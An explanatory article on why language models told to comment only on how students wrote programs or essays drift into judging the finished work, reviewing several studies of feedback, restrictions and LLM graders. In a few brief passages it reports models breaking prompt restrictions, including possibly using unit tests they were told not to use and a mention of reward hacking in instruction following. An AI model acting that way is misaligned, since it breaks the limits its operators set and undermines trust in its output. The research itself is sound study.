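# Why language models told to comment only on the process drift into judging the product

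## What a scope restriction asks of a model

A scope restriction is an instruction that limits what a language model may discuss, by naming the permitted subjects, the forbidden ones, or both. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people who build services on them routinely write these restrictions. For example, a business may limit its customer-service assistant to its own products, and a school may forbid its tutor to give out answers. Models often break these restrictions, and researchers have begun to study when and why.

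Suppose a programming teacher gives a model copies of a student's program saved at different stages of writing, and asks it to comment on how the student worked and say nothing about the code. Edwards, Hellas and Leinonen (2024) tried something very close to this in *On the Opportunities of Large Language Models for Programming Process Data*. One version of their prompt included the words "do not provide explicit suggestions on how to improve the code". In one of the resulting sets of feedback, the model remarked that the student wrote large blocks of code before testing any of them. It advised the student to build and test a small piece first, such as a function that adds up the factors of a number. This complies with the teacher's request because it is about how the student worked. In the same set, the model also remarked that the program repeats calculations it could avoid, and that its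 `factorSum` function returns a count which the rest of the program does not seem to use. That remark violates the request because it criticizes the code as it stands, even though it mentions an edit the student made.

A comment that follows the restriction is process feedback, which is about how the work was planned, ordered, tested and revised. Product feedback is about the work itself, finished or not, such as a program's efficiency or variable names. In education research, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) makes a similar distinction between feedback on the task (is the result correct?) and feedback on the process (what strategies did the student use?). It adds two further levels, for how students monitor their own work and for remarks about the student as a person. The paper uses "process" a little more broadly, since a teacher can recommend a strategy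 without having watched the student work.

A teacher might want feedback on process alone because students already get plenty on the finished program. Automated graders have assessed students' programs for more than half a century, but comments on how a student wrote a program are rare, as Edwards and colleagues point out, partly because the data are hard to collect. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (Taveter and Lepp, 2026) presents a tool that replays students' editing logs for their teachers, and describes what teachers miss when they see only the final submission. Some beginners first run their program late in the session, or never run it. Others paste in large amounts of code, or make one trial-and-error change after another. The finished file may show none of this, and by the time it arrives, the chance to help has often passed. Taveter and Lepp also cite earlier work in which feedback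 based on such logs improved exam results and reduced the time that students, especially beginners, spent on tasks.

While an exercise is still open, a comment on working habits leaves the student to find the fix, which a comment on the code can give away. The comment on habits also still applies to next week's exercise.

Product feedback can still be useful. In their meta-analysis of 435 studies, Wisniewski and colleagues found the largest effect on learning, 0.99 standard deviations, for high-information feedback, which tells students what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time. Such feedback covers both task and process. Corrective feedback, which tells students only whether they were right and what the correct answer is, had an effect of 0.46. The higher figure rests on only 42 measured effects, against 238 for corrective feedback, but it doesn't support the idea that students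 learn most from process comments alone. A teacher who puts the code off limits is better understood as dividing up the work and leaving the code to a grader, a test suite or a later review by the teacher.

### Four kinds of restriction

The request to leave the code alone forbids a topic. Other restrictions forbid a word, a form, or the use of some material in the prompt. The way to check whether a model obeyed depends on the kind of restriction.

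The simplest restrictions are bans on words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a target word without using any of the words on a list. The prompt also bans every word from the same root, so a ban on "swim" would cover "swimmer". Restrictions on form rule out features such as code blocks, headings or bulleted lists, whatever the text is about. Under Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, which Lawfare quoted, the model should always leave out bullet points, headers or lists if a person asks it to.

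A short program can check both by searching the response for the banned word, or for the marks that open a code block or a list item, without interpreting the text. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, defines its "lexicon" constraints as checks on whether particular words, phrases or symbols appear. IFEval and IFBench, two widely used tests of instruction following, use such programs to check length, keywords and format, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026).

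An instruction that is easy to check can still be hard to follow. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, all since superseded, 4,000 writing prompts with up to 20 requirements each. Mixtral-8x-7B avoided forbidden keywords in 75% of its responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash in more than 99%. The spread was far wider for an instruction to arrange the body of the text in dashed lists, which Llama 3.3 70B followed 99% of the time and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 only 7%.

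A ban on a subject gives a program nothing definite to search for. Both comments on the student's program mention a function and the sum of a number's factors, so a filter for programming vocabulary would throw out the good comment along with the bad one. A word search can also miss traces of a banned subject. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), an instruction to avoid a concept removed every explicit mention of it from the models' text, but the text stayed closer in meaning to that concept than text from prompts in which the concept never came up. The shift was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and nothing like an open discussion of the concept.

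Somebody has to read the response to decide what it is about. *The Stability Trap* (2026) separates instructions with a true-or-false answer from those that depend on interpretation, such as a rule about tone. It then divides the true-or-false group into matters of format and matters that take reading comprehension. A subject ban mostly belongs with reading comprehension. Most comments are plainly about either the code or the way the student worked, and a careful reader can sort them. Others, such as advice to split a program into functions, could be about either, so readers need agreed rules for them.

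The reader can be another language model, called an LLM judge, though it makes somewhat more errors than a second person would. Purpura and colleagues used one to check requirements that their programs could not, such as a consistent tone or evidence for every claim. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge agreed with two human experts at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94.

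Compliance with restrictions on the use of material is even harder to check. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave models programming tasks along with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code produces the right results. In some conditions the prompt added "You must NOT use them to write your code". Even an expert reader may be unable to tell whether a model obeyed, because a correct solution can look the same either way. Detecting a breach requires comparing the results with those for the same tasks without tests in the prompt. If a model solves many more tasks when it can see the forbidden tests, they have influenced its code. This comparison provides evidence about a whole set of runs, but seldom proves that the model used the tests for any single answer.

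Real prompts mix restrictions that a program can check with restrictions that need a reader. A tutoring prompt in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) contains the rule "No code snippets or solution". A program can find a snippet, but only a reader would notice a tutor giving the solution away in ordinary English.

### Prompts and training

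A chat model's prompt is everything it receives before it answers, which includes the request, any pasted material such as the student's snapshots, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company or person running a service puts before the conversation, often where the user can't see them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to". Anthropic wants Claude to follow such a line even when the airline gives no reason, much as a new employee would, provided that a legitimate business could plausibly have one.

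OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which developers and users can override much of a model's usual behaviour. By both companies' standards, a model should respect a harmless request to leave the code alone, and a model that doesn't is failing to meet them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its specification, and that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

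In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a vast amount of text. Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) explains that this stage gives the model its general knowledge. The finished model also writes one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. A restriction in the prompt is part of that text, so it can make forbidden continuations less probable, but it does not block them.

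Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests paired with good responses. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Without it, a model might well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from preferences, people compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second model to predict those choices, then use its scores as the reward for training the chat model. The chat model will therefore tend to produce whatever the raters tended to like, even in situations that no rater saw.

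Reasoning models generate working text before they answer, in which they may restate the instructions, make a plan or check a draft. They learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can verify. OpenAI notes that its specification once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, and that its current models learn to do this in training.

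### Possible explanations for violations

Five things might lead a model to break a restriction in its prompt. They can act together, and a single violating response is rarely enough to tell which of them caused it.

- An unclear boundary: the prompt, or the subject itself, leaves it open which side of the line a comment falls on.
- A strong prior towards the forbidden content: the model would very probably have produced that content anyway, a probability that *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures for single words under the name "semantic pressure".
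- Trained habits: training rewarded the very behaviour that the restriction forbids, as it might if a model learned the norm in Askell and colleagues that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one.
- A competing goal: the prompt also sets a task that the model can do better by breaking the restriction, such as writing code that passes the visible tests.
- Pressure over several turns: the model keeps to the restriction at first and breaks it later, as follow-up requests accumulate.

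## Feedback on how students wrote their programs

Edwards and colleagues studied whether a language model could read the record of a student at work and give useful advice on working habits. They noticed the drift into commenting on the code while reading the results, and reported it in about a page of observations near the end of the article. Because they did not set out to test whether models obey restrictions, the study lacks detail in places where an experiment on that question would be thorough.

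### The data and the prompts

The data came from an introductory Python course at Utah State University. A plug-in for the students' code editor logged every keystroke of 44 students on eight assignments, about a million events. The case study used five of the students and three of the assignments. One assignment was to find "fluky numbers", which depend on the sum of a number's factors and a random number generator. Another was to simulate a zookeeper checking pens for elephants 100,000 times and work out the chance of finding one in each pen. The third was to print a pyramid of numbers.

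Keystroke logs are too detailed for this purpose, and students may submit their work too rarely to show how it developed. The researchers therefore rebuilt each program as it stood at the start, at the end, and just before every break of five minutes or more. In an earlier statistical model, the chance that a student had disengaged was 50% once a break reached five minutes. The 15 programs yielded 115 snapshots, from three for one student's zookeeper program to 16 for another's fluky numbers program.

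At first the snapshots included timestamps, but the models handled them badly. If a student had left the program alone for several days, a model might suggest that the student had spent those days thinking hard about the problem. The authors removed the timestamps, leaving a numbered series of steps, each containing the code at that point.

The final feedback prompt, which the paper prints in full, tells the model to act as a teaching assistant who is expert in analysing "programming process data". It then gives the assignment handout, explains the format of the steps, and asks for suggestions, addressed to the student, on how to improve the programming process. It adds the instruction "Only provide improvement suggestions based on the data" and ends with the snapshots. A second, almost identical prompt asks for a summary of how the student built the program and ends with "Do not provide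 any suggestions or feedback."

In March and April 2024, the researchers sent both prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMa2 70B Chat. They thought the standard GPT-4 was the better model but didn't use it because their version accepted only about 8,000 tokens. They planned to collect 45 summaries and 45 pieces of feedback, but LLaMa2 failed once on each task because the prompt was too long, which left 88 outputs.

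### What the models wrote

One of the researchers first checked whether each output did roughly what the prompt asked.

| Model | Acceptable feedback | Acceptable summaries | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 3,086 characters |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1,814 characters |
| LLaMa2 70B Chat | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 1,943 characters |

Feedback failed this check mainly when it contained nothing explicit about the process and only generic improvements, such as a more efficient algorithm or type hints (notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds). A response with one remark on working habits and six on the code could pass, so the feedback column doesn't show how often the models avoided commenting on the code.

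The paper reports that "every single summary and feedback output" included something about the code rather than the process. Combined with the table, this means that 32 pieces of feedback discussed both the code and the process. Most of the other 12 that the models produced made no explicit comment on the process.

The two comments described earlier, one on testing small pieces first and one on `factorSum`, come from a single mixed response to a fluky-numbers program. In the `factorSum` comment, the model also invites the student to consider "how you might optimize this process", meaning the calculation. The authors suspect from this wording that the model confused running the program with writing it. They may be right, but programmers often call a calculation a process, and a model can use the word in both senses without confusing them.

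Some of the other comments in the paper are what a teacher would want. The models often noticed when a student had added code and then removed it. One model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, praised a student for experimenting with the random number generator in steps 1 and 3 before relying on it. Another student was told they had started coding without first working out the algorithm. These comments depend on the order of the snapshots, so the finished program alone would not support them.

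At the other extreme, one response recommended replacing `random.randint` with `random.randrange` because it was supposedly faster. This advice is about the code, and it is also wrong, since the two functions do the same thing.

Many comments mix feedback on the process with feedback on the product. One notes that a student struggled between steps 2 and 5 to centre the number pyramid, reassures the student that this is normal, and then warns against leaving commented-out code (old lines disabled but not deleted) in the final submission. When one of the researchers sorted the suggestions into themes, the common ones included variable names, code comments and dividing code into functions, alongside testing early and planning ahead.

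None of this appears in the abstract. In the version that Edwards and colleagues presented at a computing education conference in Brisbane in February 2025, the abstract opens with the claim that models "effectively provide tailored feedback", with an emphasis on incremental development, algorithmic planning and code readability, although readability is a property of the code rather than of the process of writing it. In the body of the paper, they call most of the process-related output generic.

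### Did the models break a rule?

The ban on explicit suggestions for improving code comes from one round of prompting. The authors write that other prompts included similar statements, but the final feedback prompt has no such ban. They revised their prompts repeatedly, meeting weekly to discuss the outputs, and do not report which version produced the `factorSum` comments. It is also unclear whether "every single" output means the 88 from the final prompts or all the outputs they had read, including those from earlier prompts.

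If the outputs came from the final prompt, the model had hardly any explicit rule to break. That prompt asks for advice on the programming process but never forbids comments on the code. Its one "only" restricts the model to improvements based on the data, and the data are code. A new teaching assistant given the same prompt might well make a few remarks about variable names. Those remarks would be off the subject, but they would break an explicit restriction only under the earlier prompt, which banned comments on the code.

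The ban covers only explicit suggestions for improving the code, whereas the finding includes anything that related to the code and not the process. Praise for helpful comments in a program, or a sentence in a summary that describes what a function does, counts toward the finding without breaking the ban. Half of the outputs were summaries, and it is hard to see how a model could recount how a program was made without describing the program.

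The article is not always consistent about what counts as feedback on process. Before the case study, it gives a hypothetical example of a detailed comment that "considers the process", which is "you recently modified your function 'calculateSum' but there is a small bug". The complaint about `factorSum` has almost the same form: the student changed a function, and something is wrong with it. Yet the article presents the first comment as a promising use of process data and the second as a model straying from its task. There may be a principled difference between them, but a model with a one-sentence instruction had little chance of finding it.

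The claim also counts whole responses, so a response with one remark about the code counts the same as one entirely about the code. Longer responses are more likely to include such a remark. GPT-4 Turbo's feedback ran to roughly 500 words, and the final prompt set no limit on the number of suggestions. If, for illustration, a response contains eight comments and each independently has a 40% chance of being about the code, the chance that all eight are about the process is 0.6⁸, or just under 2%. About 98% of responses would then contain at least one comment on the code, even though most comments were about the process. "Every output" is therefore compatible both with models that ignored the request and with models that mostly followed it. Telling these apart would require counting the comments, which the authors did not do.

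The paper also gives no figure for agreement between raters. One researcher did the first check, three read a subset together, and one sorted the suggestions into themes. Yet the paper calls it "actually not too difficult" to decide whether an output addresses process or code, and proposes this as one of five scores for future work. If it is that easy, a second reader could have checked the finding in an afternoon or two.

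The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Nobody gave the models the same snapshots with a plain request for feedback, so it is unclear whether the restriction failed or worked imperfectly. A plain request might have produced ten remarks about the code where the restricted prompt produced two, which would mean the restriction prevented most of them, or it might have produced the same number.

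The basic observation is probably still right. Three models from three companies strayed into judging the product, and the authors found no examples of feedback that kept to the process, though they had good reason to hope for it. However, readers cannot work out a violation rate from the paper.

### A counted comparison from the same month

Lohr, Keuning and Kiesler (2024), in *You're (Not) My Type*, came closer to one for a related task. In March 2024 they asked GPT-4 for feedback on 11 student programs, one type of feedback at a time. The six types included a verdict of correct or incorrect, an explanation of a concept, a description of a mistake, and a hint on how to proceed. The prompt defined every type and included the instruction "Do not provide any additional information that does not match the feedback type." Two experts classified the 66 messages independently and settled their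 disagreements by discussion. They worked in random order, without knowing which type GPT-4 had been asked for, so their expectations could not influence the result.

The requested type was present in 63 of the 66 messages. The authors counted 19 messages (29%) that also contained a type nobody had asked for, though their table of individual messages seems to show about 25. Either way, most messages kept to the restriction.

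When asked for a hint on how to proceed, the model often described the mistake as well. Lohr and colleagues doubt that a hint can always avoid this, since telling a student what to do next tends to reveal what is wrong. When asked only for a verdict, the model added nothing extra in the final test. In an early trial, however, GPT-4 wrote 290 words on average where the researchers expected no more than five. They added an instruction to give the verdict and nothing else, and in the next trial it did. They also told it never to refer to the teacher's sample solution, which was in the prompt and which it had kept mentioning. None of the 18 messages in the next trial referred to it.

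These before-and-after trials were small, and the researchers changed several instructions at once, but the results suggest that a model of that generation could obey "nothing else" when the boundary between permitted and forbidden content was clear, and that it slipped mostly where the two overlapped. Lohr and colleagues did not test process feedback. The closest category in the classification they used covers problem-solving strategies and students' awareness of their own performance, and they left it out of the experiment. They also used only complete or nearly complete programs, so their 29% can't be compared directly with the other study's "every output".

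### Why the models strayed

Edwards and colleagues write that, in retrospect, the drift should not have surprised them. They offer several reasons, all proposed after the fact and none tested.

One plausible explanation is that models learn from text people have written, and very little of that text is about the process of programming. Finished programs and discussions of their faults are common online, but records of someone writing a program are scarce. A later paper, *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025), shows that such records contain information that finished programs lack. It used editing histories from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn simple programming. Language models trained on the real histories were better at modelling the varied ways students behave than models trained only on the final programs or on artificial histories.

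But that experiment was about predicting students, and a lack of knowledge about one topic doesn't necessarily make a model switch to another. A model with little training data on working habits could write a few dull sentences about them and stop. Scarce training data explain why the process advice was weak better than they explain why so much code advice came with it.

The paper's remarks about people are more helpful for the second half. Programmers and teachers are used to thinking about code and seldom think about how it reached its final form, so they tend to judge a snapshot as a finished piece of work. A model that has learned from their writing would do the same. In one example from the study that fits this well, a student had put an obscenity in a comment in the first snapshot, and the model advised keeping comments professional, as if the student had handed that draft in. In the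 terms used earlier, the model has a strong prior towards the forbidden content, because the most probable continuation of a request for feedback on code is a code review.

The paper also appeals to working memory. Reading code is already demanding, and comparing a snapshot with the one before it requires a reader to hold roughly twice as much in mind. This argument is about human readers, and the paper extends it to models only by analogy. It also fits badly with the paper's case, a page later, for using language models, which is that they have "vast memory resources" and can take in far more versions of a program than a person can. Having all the snapshots in the prompt does not guarantee a good comparison, but the models did notice code appearing and disappearing between steps, so they were making comparisons of some kind.

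There is also less advice to give about process than about code. For code, a teacher can comment on names, comments, duplication, the complexity of the algorithm, the division into functions and much else. For the process, the authors can think of little beyond incremental development, breaking the problem down early, and planning ahead. They mention this to explain why the process comments were so generic, but it may explain the drift just as well. With no limit on the number of suggestions, a model that had already advised the student to plan, split up the problem and test early would have little left to write about except the code. If so, asking for only two suggestions should produce far fewer remarks about code. The authors note that responses were often too long and that a teacher would need to limit them, but they did not try a limit on this question.

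The study contains some evidence against a more general explanation, that these models were simply bad at obeying words like "only" and "do not". The summary prompt used both, and the authors report that the models kept summaries and feedback apart extremely well, with no summary focusing on feedback or the reverse. Yet the same models, given the same snapshots, strayed from the instruction to comment only on the process.

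This evidence is good, but less decisive than it looks, because the standard was gentler. An output failed the restriction on code if it said anything about the code, but failed this one only if it focused on the wrong task. The comment on the number pyramid retells what the student did over several steps before it gives any advice, so by the stricter standard it contains some summary. Summary and feedback are also easier to tell apart than comments on process and comments on code. A summary recounts what happened and feedback recommends something, so nearly every sentence differs in form, whereas comments on process and on code can share the same form and the same nouns. The contrast therefore rules out a general failure to follow restrictions, but doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the difficulty of telling process from code.

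### A prompt full of code

The paper gives less attention to what the models were shown. Apart from the instructions and the handout, the prompt contained only the student's code, in up to 16 versions. It included no times, error messages, or record of when the student had run the program, so the models could learn about the process only from the differences between one version and the next.

*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) separates the features of a submitted program, such as its size, layout, names, comments and functions, from process evidence, which comes from the program's recorded history: when the student worked, how often and how close to the deadline they saved versions to the shared record, and how much they changed each time. The 2024 prompts contained plenty of the first kind of evidence, but the only process evidence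 in them was the order of the versions and the amount of change, which a model would have to work out by comparing the versions.

Even the advice to test small pieces first went beyond this evidence. The snapshots could show that a large block had appeared between two breaks, but not whether the student had run parts of it in the meantime. The model's guess that the student had not may have been right, since beginners often work that way, but the advice would have suited almost any beginner.

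The handout also steered the feedback towards the code. For the fluky numbers assignment, it gave explicit hints on how to solve the problem efficiently, and one response praised a student for following such a hint, calling it "crucial for optimizing performance". Feedback on process should not cover efficiency, but the handout had introduced the subject into the prompt.

Finer records would give a model more of the process to comment on. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stores a version of a student's files at every save, captures unsaved edits, and aligns both with the student's conversations with an AI assistant. In a course with 41 students, the replay showed one student spending 11 minutes on the same error, which came back three times because the assistant's fixes were superficial. A teacher would want to know this, but if snapshots were taken only before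 breaks of five minutes or more, the whole episode could have fallen between two of them. Edwards and colleagues found their own snapshots too far apart and often lost track of the work when reading from one to the next. They suggest letting students watch a replay of their keystrokes alongside the feedback.

The unclear boundary and the code-filled prompt together seem enough to explain most of what happened, and the lack of a length limit seems to have made it worse. One test is to describe the same sessions to a model as a list of events (60 lines added, program run, error, 20 lines deleted) without showing it the code. If the remarks about variable names and efficiency disappeared, the code in the prompt was the cause. This would show little about whether the model follows instructions, since it can hardly criticize code it has not seen, but it would give the teacher the feedback they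 had asked for.

### Since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The three models that Edwards and colleagues used are long out of date, and none was a reasoning model that could check a draft against its instructions before answering. Edwards and colleagues expected newer models and better data formats to improve on their results. Their finding is best read as a description of what chat models did in the spring of 2024 with these prompts. It is unknown whether a current model would still comment on the code when explicitly told not to. The final prompt would probably still draw some remarks about the code from any model, and from many people, because its boundary is unclear.

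Research on feedback for programmers has mostly not dealt with feedback on how they wrote their programs. *Learning Code-Edit Embedding to Model Student Debugging Behavior* (2025) points out that work with language models has mainly looked at single submissions and not at how a student's code progresses. It uses the edits between submissions, but its aim is to suggest the next change to the code. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* also focuses on errors in the program, and it measures the students' process without commenting on it. Students who received feedback from a model reached a solution faster than those who saw only compiler messages, and the less guided kinds of feedback did slightly better. The study by He and colleagues applies a language model to process data, sorting students' requests to the assistant into 17 kinds of behaviour,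 but the model gives the students no advice.

*Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) is the nearest thing to a successor in programming. It uses GPT-4o to comment on a student's high-level plan, and on data from an introductory course the feedback was more accurate than that of traditional code analysis. Smaller models also did well after further training. The model infers the plan from one submitted program, so it can identify a poor plan but not whether the student planned first or arrived at the plan by accident through trial and error. This limits what otherwise looks like progress on the original problem, since planning is one of the few things that process advice covers. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) is a closer successor to feedback drawn from keystroke records, and applies the idea to teaching essay writing.

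## Feedback on how students wrote their essays

The models in the programming study strayed from the process into the product, but in a 2025 study of essay writing, remarks about the process appeared in a judgement that was meant to rest on the product. For *Can You See Me Think?*, Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas asked 52 undergraduates, all non-native English speakers, to write an essay in 20 minutes. Their website saved a copy of the text every three minutes, and another when the student started to backspace. The paper calls the backspace copies keylogs, though they record the text around deletions and not the timing of every key.

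Google's Gemini Flash then gave feedback on each essay twice, once with only the finished essay and once with the snapshots and keylogs as well. Both times it scored the thesis, organization, language and engagement with the question from 1 to 5 and briefly justified each score. When it had the snapshots and keylogs, it also wrote a separate Part 2 about how the student had revised. The scores were to depend on the final essay alone, since that is what teachers normally grade.

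### Process information in the scored feedback

When Gemini was given only the essay, none of the 52 pieces of scored feedback mentioned revision. When it was also given the record, 12 of the 52 did, excluding Part 2. In one, it took the "numerous backspace revisions" in the first sentence as a sign that the student had been unsure at the start, and concluded that the student needed to plan more before writing.

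The zero is unsurprising, because a model given no record of backspaces can mention them only by inventing them. The paper calls the 12 remarks unprompted, which is too strong, because the longer prompt told the model to consider revision behaviour in its evaluation and to reflect on hesitation or bursts of rewriting where this was meaningful. The prompt restricted what the scores could depend on, but apparently did not forbid mentioning the process in the comments beside them. The remarks therefore spilled over from one section of the response into another, and should not be counted as disobedience.

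Still, each of these comments was supposed to justify a score. If the model gives backspacing as a reason for a score, the score may have depended on it. But a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at a score, so the scores themselves ought to be better evidence.

Most of the scores didn't change. The language score, for example, was the same in both conditions for 42 of the 52 essays. Only organization differed significantly, by half a point on average (p = 0.0046), but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The table gives the difference as the first condition minus the second, which would mean that seeing the record lowered the score. The text gives it as the second minus the first and reports a rise.

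Assuming whole-number scores, the table's essay counts rule out a half-point fall in the average organization score. By the table's definition, 10 essays lost points for organization when the model saw the record and 15 gained. For the average to drop by half a point, those 10 would have to lose 4.1 points each, and a score between 1 and 5 can fall by only 4. A rise is arithmetically possible, but the 15 essays would have to gain at least 2.4 points each on average, which is suspiciously large. Another row gives an average difference of 0.18 for the thesis score with a p-value of 1.0000, which a paired t-test produces only when the average difference is zero. The organization result needs checking against the individual scores before anyone relies on it.

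If the score did rise, the paper's explanation is that the record let the model see the student's work on structure and reward it. The paper treats this as an improvement. But the essay was the same in both conditions, and the score was supposed to depend only on the essay. The record may have led the model to read the structure more carefully, or the model may have given marks for effort. Grades from human teachers would help to separate these possibilities, but the study has none.

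The record may not have caused the change in the organization score, because the second prompt also added an instruction about revision and a request for Part 2. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's verdict on one criterion can change just because it judges other criteria in the same response. When Qwen3-32B checked medical conversations against lists of criteria, 89% of its verdicts on single criteria were the same whether it judged them together or one by one. Every verdict matched in only 36% of the conversations. So the request for Part 2 could have changed the organization score by itself. Zafar and her co-authors could have tested this by supplying the record and asking only for the scores.

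Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test of whether models let things they were told to ignore affect a score. They wrote 60 correct answers to questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three ways, with grammar mistakes, in slang, and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker, and tried to keep the content the same. They told two models to grade only the content and not to penalize style. For essays in slang, Llama 3.3 70B took off an average of 1.90 points out of 10, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20. Programming answers lost almost no points.

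This is much closer to a violation, because the score seems to have changed over something the prompt explicitly ruled out. But Jadhav and colleagues didn't run the models without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty. Slang can also make an argument vaguer, which makes content and style harder to separate in an essay than in arithmetic.

Human graders have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality of an essay affects the scores for others. On the two sets of essays where the study could fairly compare models with humans, no model showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. A teacher who had watched a student struggle might well grade the essay differently too.

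### Two parts in one response

Asking for comments on the essay and on the revisions in separate parts gives each kind of comment its own place. It also makes comments in the wrong part easy to count, and the researchers counted 12. In the programming study, the two kinds of comment were mixed together, and nobody counted them.

In 40 of the 52 responses, the scored part contained nothing about revision, though the prompt had invited the model to consider it. The study can't show that separating the two kinds of comment caused this seemingly encouraging result, because the model was never asked for both in a single undivided response. A model with the same record but no Part 2 might have put process remarks into all 52 responses, or into the same 12.

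The paper also gives no count of how often comments about the essay itself appeared in Part 2, the section reserved for feedback on the writing process. Such comments would be the closest parallel to the programming study. Some evidently did appear, since the paper's list of typical Part 2 comments includes "The essay lacks a clear thesis until the final paragraph", which a reader could say without knowing anything about how the student wrote it.

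### Noticing a revision and knowing its cause

Part 2 usually went beyond describing what the student did. It mentioned pauses, which show up as gaps between timestamps, in 46 of the 52 responses. It mentioned uncertainty or struggle in the same number, though uncertainty has to be inferred.

To see whether the model was making things up, the authors checked a random sample of Part 2 comments against the records. They report that every comment they checked matched a real event, but they don't give the sample size and print only three examples. In one, a student had made only small changes after the twelfth minute, and the model inferred that the student had "reached a point of relative satisfaction with their structure and argument". The authors marked the comment as correct because the record showed no restructuring after that point. But a lack of restructuring doesn't establish that the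 student was satisfied. With eight minutes left, the student may have been hurrying to finish.

Students are in a better position to say what they were thinking, and two papers report surveys of them. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (Zafar, Minhas and colleagues, 2025), 18 students gave the system an average of 4.2 out of 5 for identifying where they had revised or hesitated, and 3.9 for matching their thought process. A later paper with the same main title (Zafar and Yousaf, 2026) reports a survey of 43 of the 52 students who had used such a system. These may be the same 52 who wrote the essays in the main study. Of those surveyed, 41 (95.3%) agreed that the system had identified where they revised or hesitated, and 32 (74.4%) agreed that its analysis "reflected my actual thought process". On the second question, nine chose the neutral answer and two disagreed.

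The written answers give examples of the misreadings. The system interpreted one student's backspacing as self-doubt, when the student had been typing fast and correcting spelling. Another student revised less towards the end because they had run out of time, but the system attributed this to stronger focus. In the earlier study, the model had inferred satisfaction from the same kind of evidence, and the researchers counted that comment as correct.

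The format of the records makes the first of these mistakes easy to make. They are built around backspaces, so a corrected typo and an abandoned idea both appear as deletions, and the model has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart. Some students also objected that the feedback criticized mistakes they had already fixed. In the smaller survey, 10 of 18 students were uneasy about this, compared with 2 of 43 in the larger one, which used narrower categories and two human coders. A corrected mistake is no longer in the essay, so criticizing it amounts to reviewing a draft as though the student had handed it in.

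Even 74.4% may overstate the system's accuracy. The students answered after reading its account of them, and a remark such as "you struggled to find the right wording" would fit almost anyone writing under time pressure in a second language. Showing some students the comments on someone else's record and counting how many agreed would help test this.

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference more directly. Sixteen people writing short stories reported, whenever they got stuck, which of six activities they were doing, such as generating ideas, organizing them or revising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, then tried to name the activity from the text and a summary of the writer's recent typing, deleting and scrolling. It agreed with the writers more often when it had the summary than when it saw only the text.

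The log therefore helped, but a model could agree with these writers fairly often without understanding them. The averages in the paper imply that the writers chose idea generation in 81 of their 152 reports, so a program that always gave this answer would have been right 53% of the time. With the six activities merged into three, always answering "planning" would have been right 74% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues also included in the model's prompt descriptions of how writers typically behave during each activity, which they had drawn from the same sessions.

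Newer models have trouble with an earlier step, deciding what counts as one revision. If a writer changes "in a week" to "in a few weeks", software that compares the drafts may record two edits, though the writer made one decision. In *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026) had experts judge whether each of 4,344 pairs of neighbouring edits served a single purpose, and asked models the same question. GPT-5.5 did no better than a simple rule that groups changes with no unchanged text between them. A smaller model trained further on the task did slightly better than the rule.

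Feedback on the process is harder to write than feedback on the product. If a model says that an essay has no clear thesis, the student can check the essay and agree or disagree. A comment on a pause is useful only if it gets the reason for the pause right, and the record usually doesn't include the reason. Wu, Mohd Kasim and Abd Razak (2026) point out in *From product scoring to online language processing* that a pause can mean a writer is struggling with the language or deliberately checking a claim. A writer who is struggling may need help with vocabulary, while one who is checking a claim is doing what good writers do. If a model describes only the recorded events, such as a deleted sentence, its feedback will be accurate but rather dull, because the student already knows about them. This may be another reason why models drift towards the product, where they can say something specific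 without guessing what the student was thinking.

One alternative is to leave the explanation to the writer. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that lets writers search their revision history and ask questions about it. The editor labels stretches of work as planning, drafting or reviewing, and writers compare the labels with what they remember.

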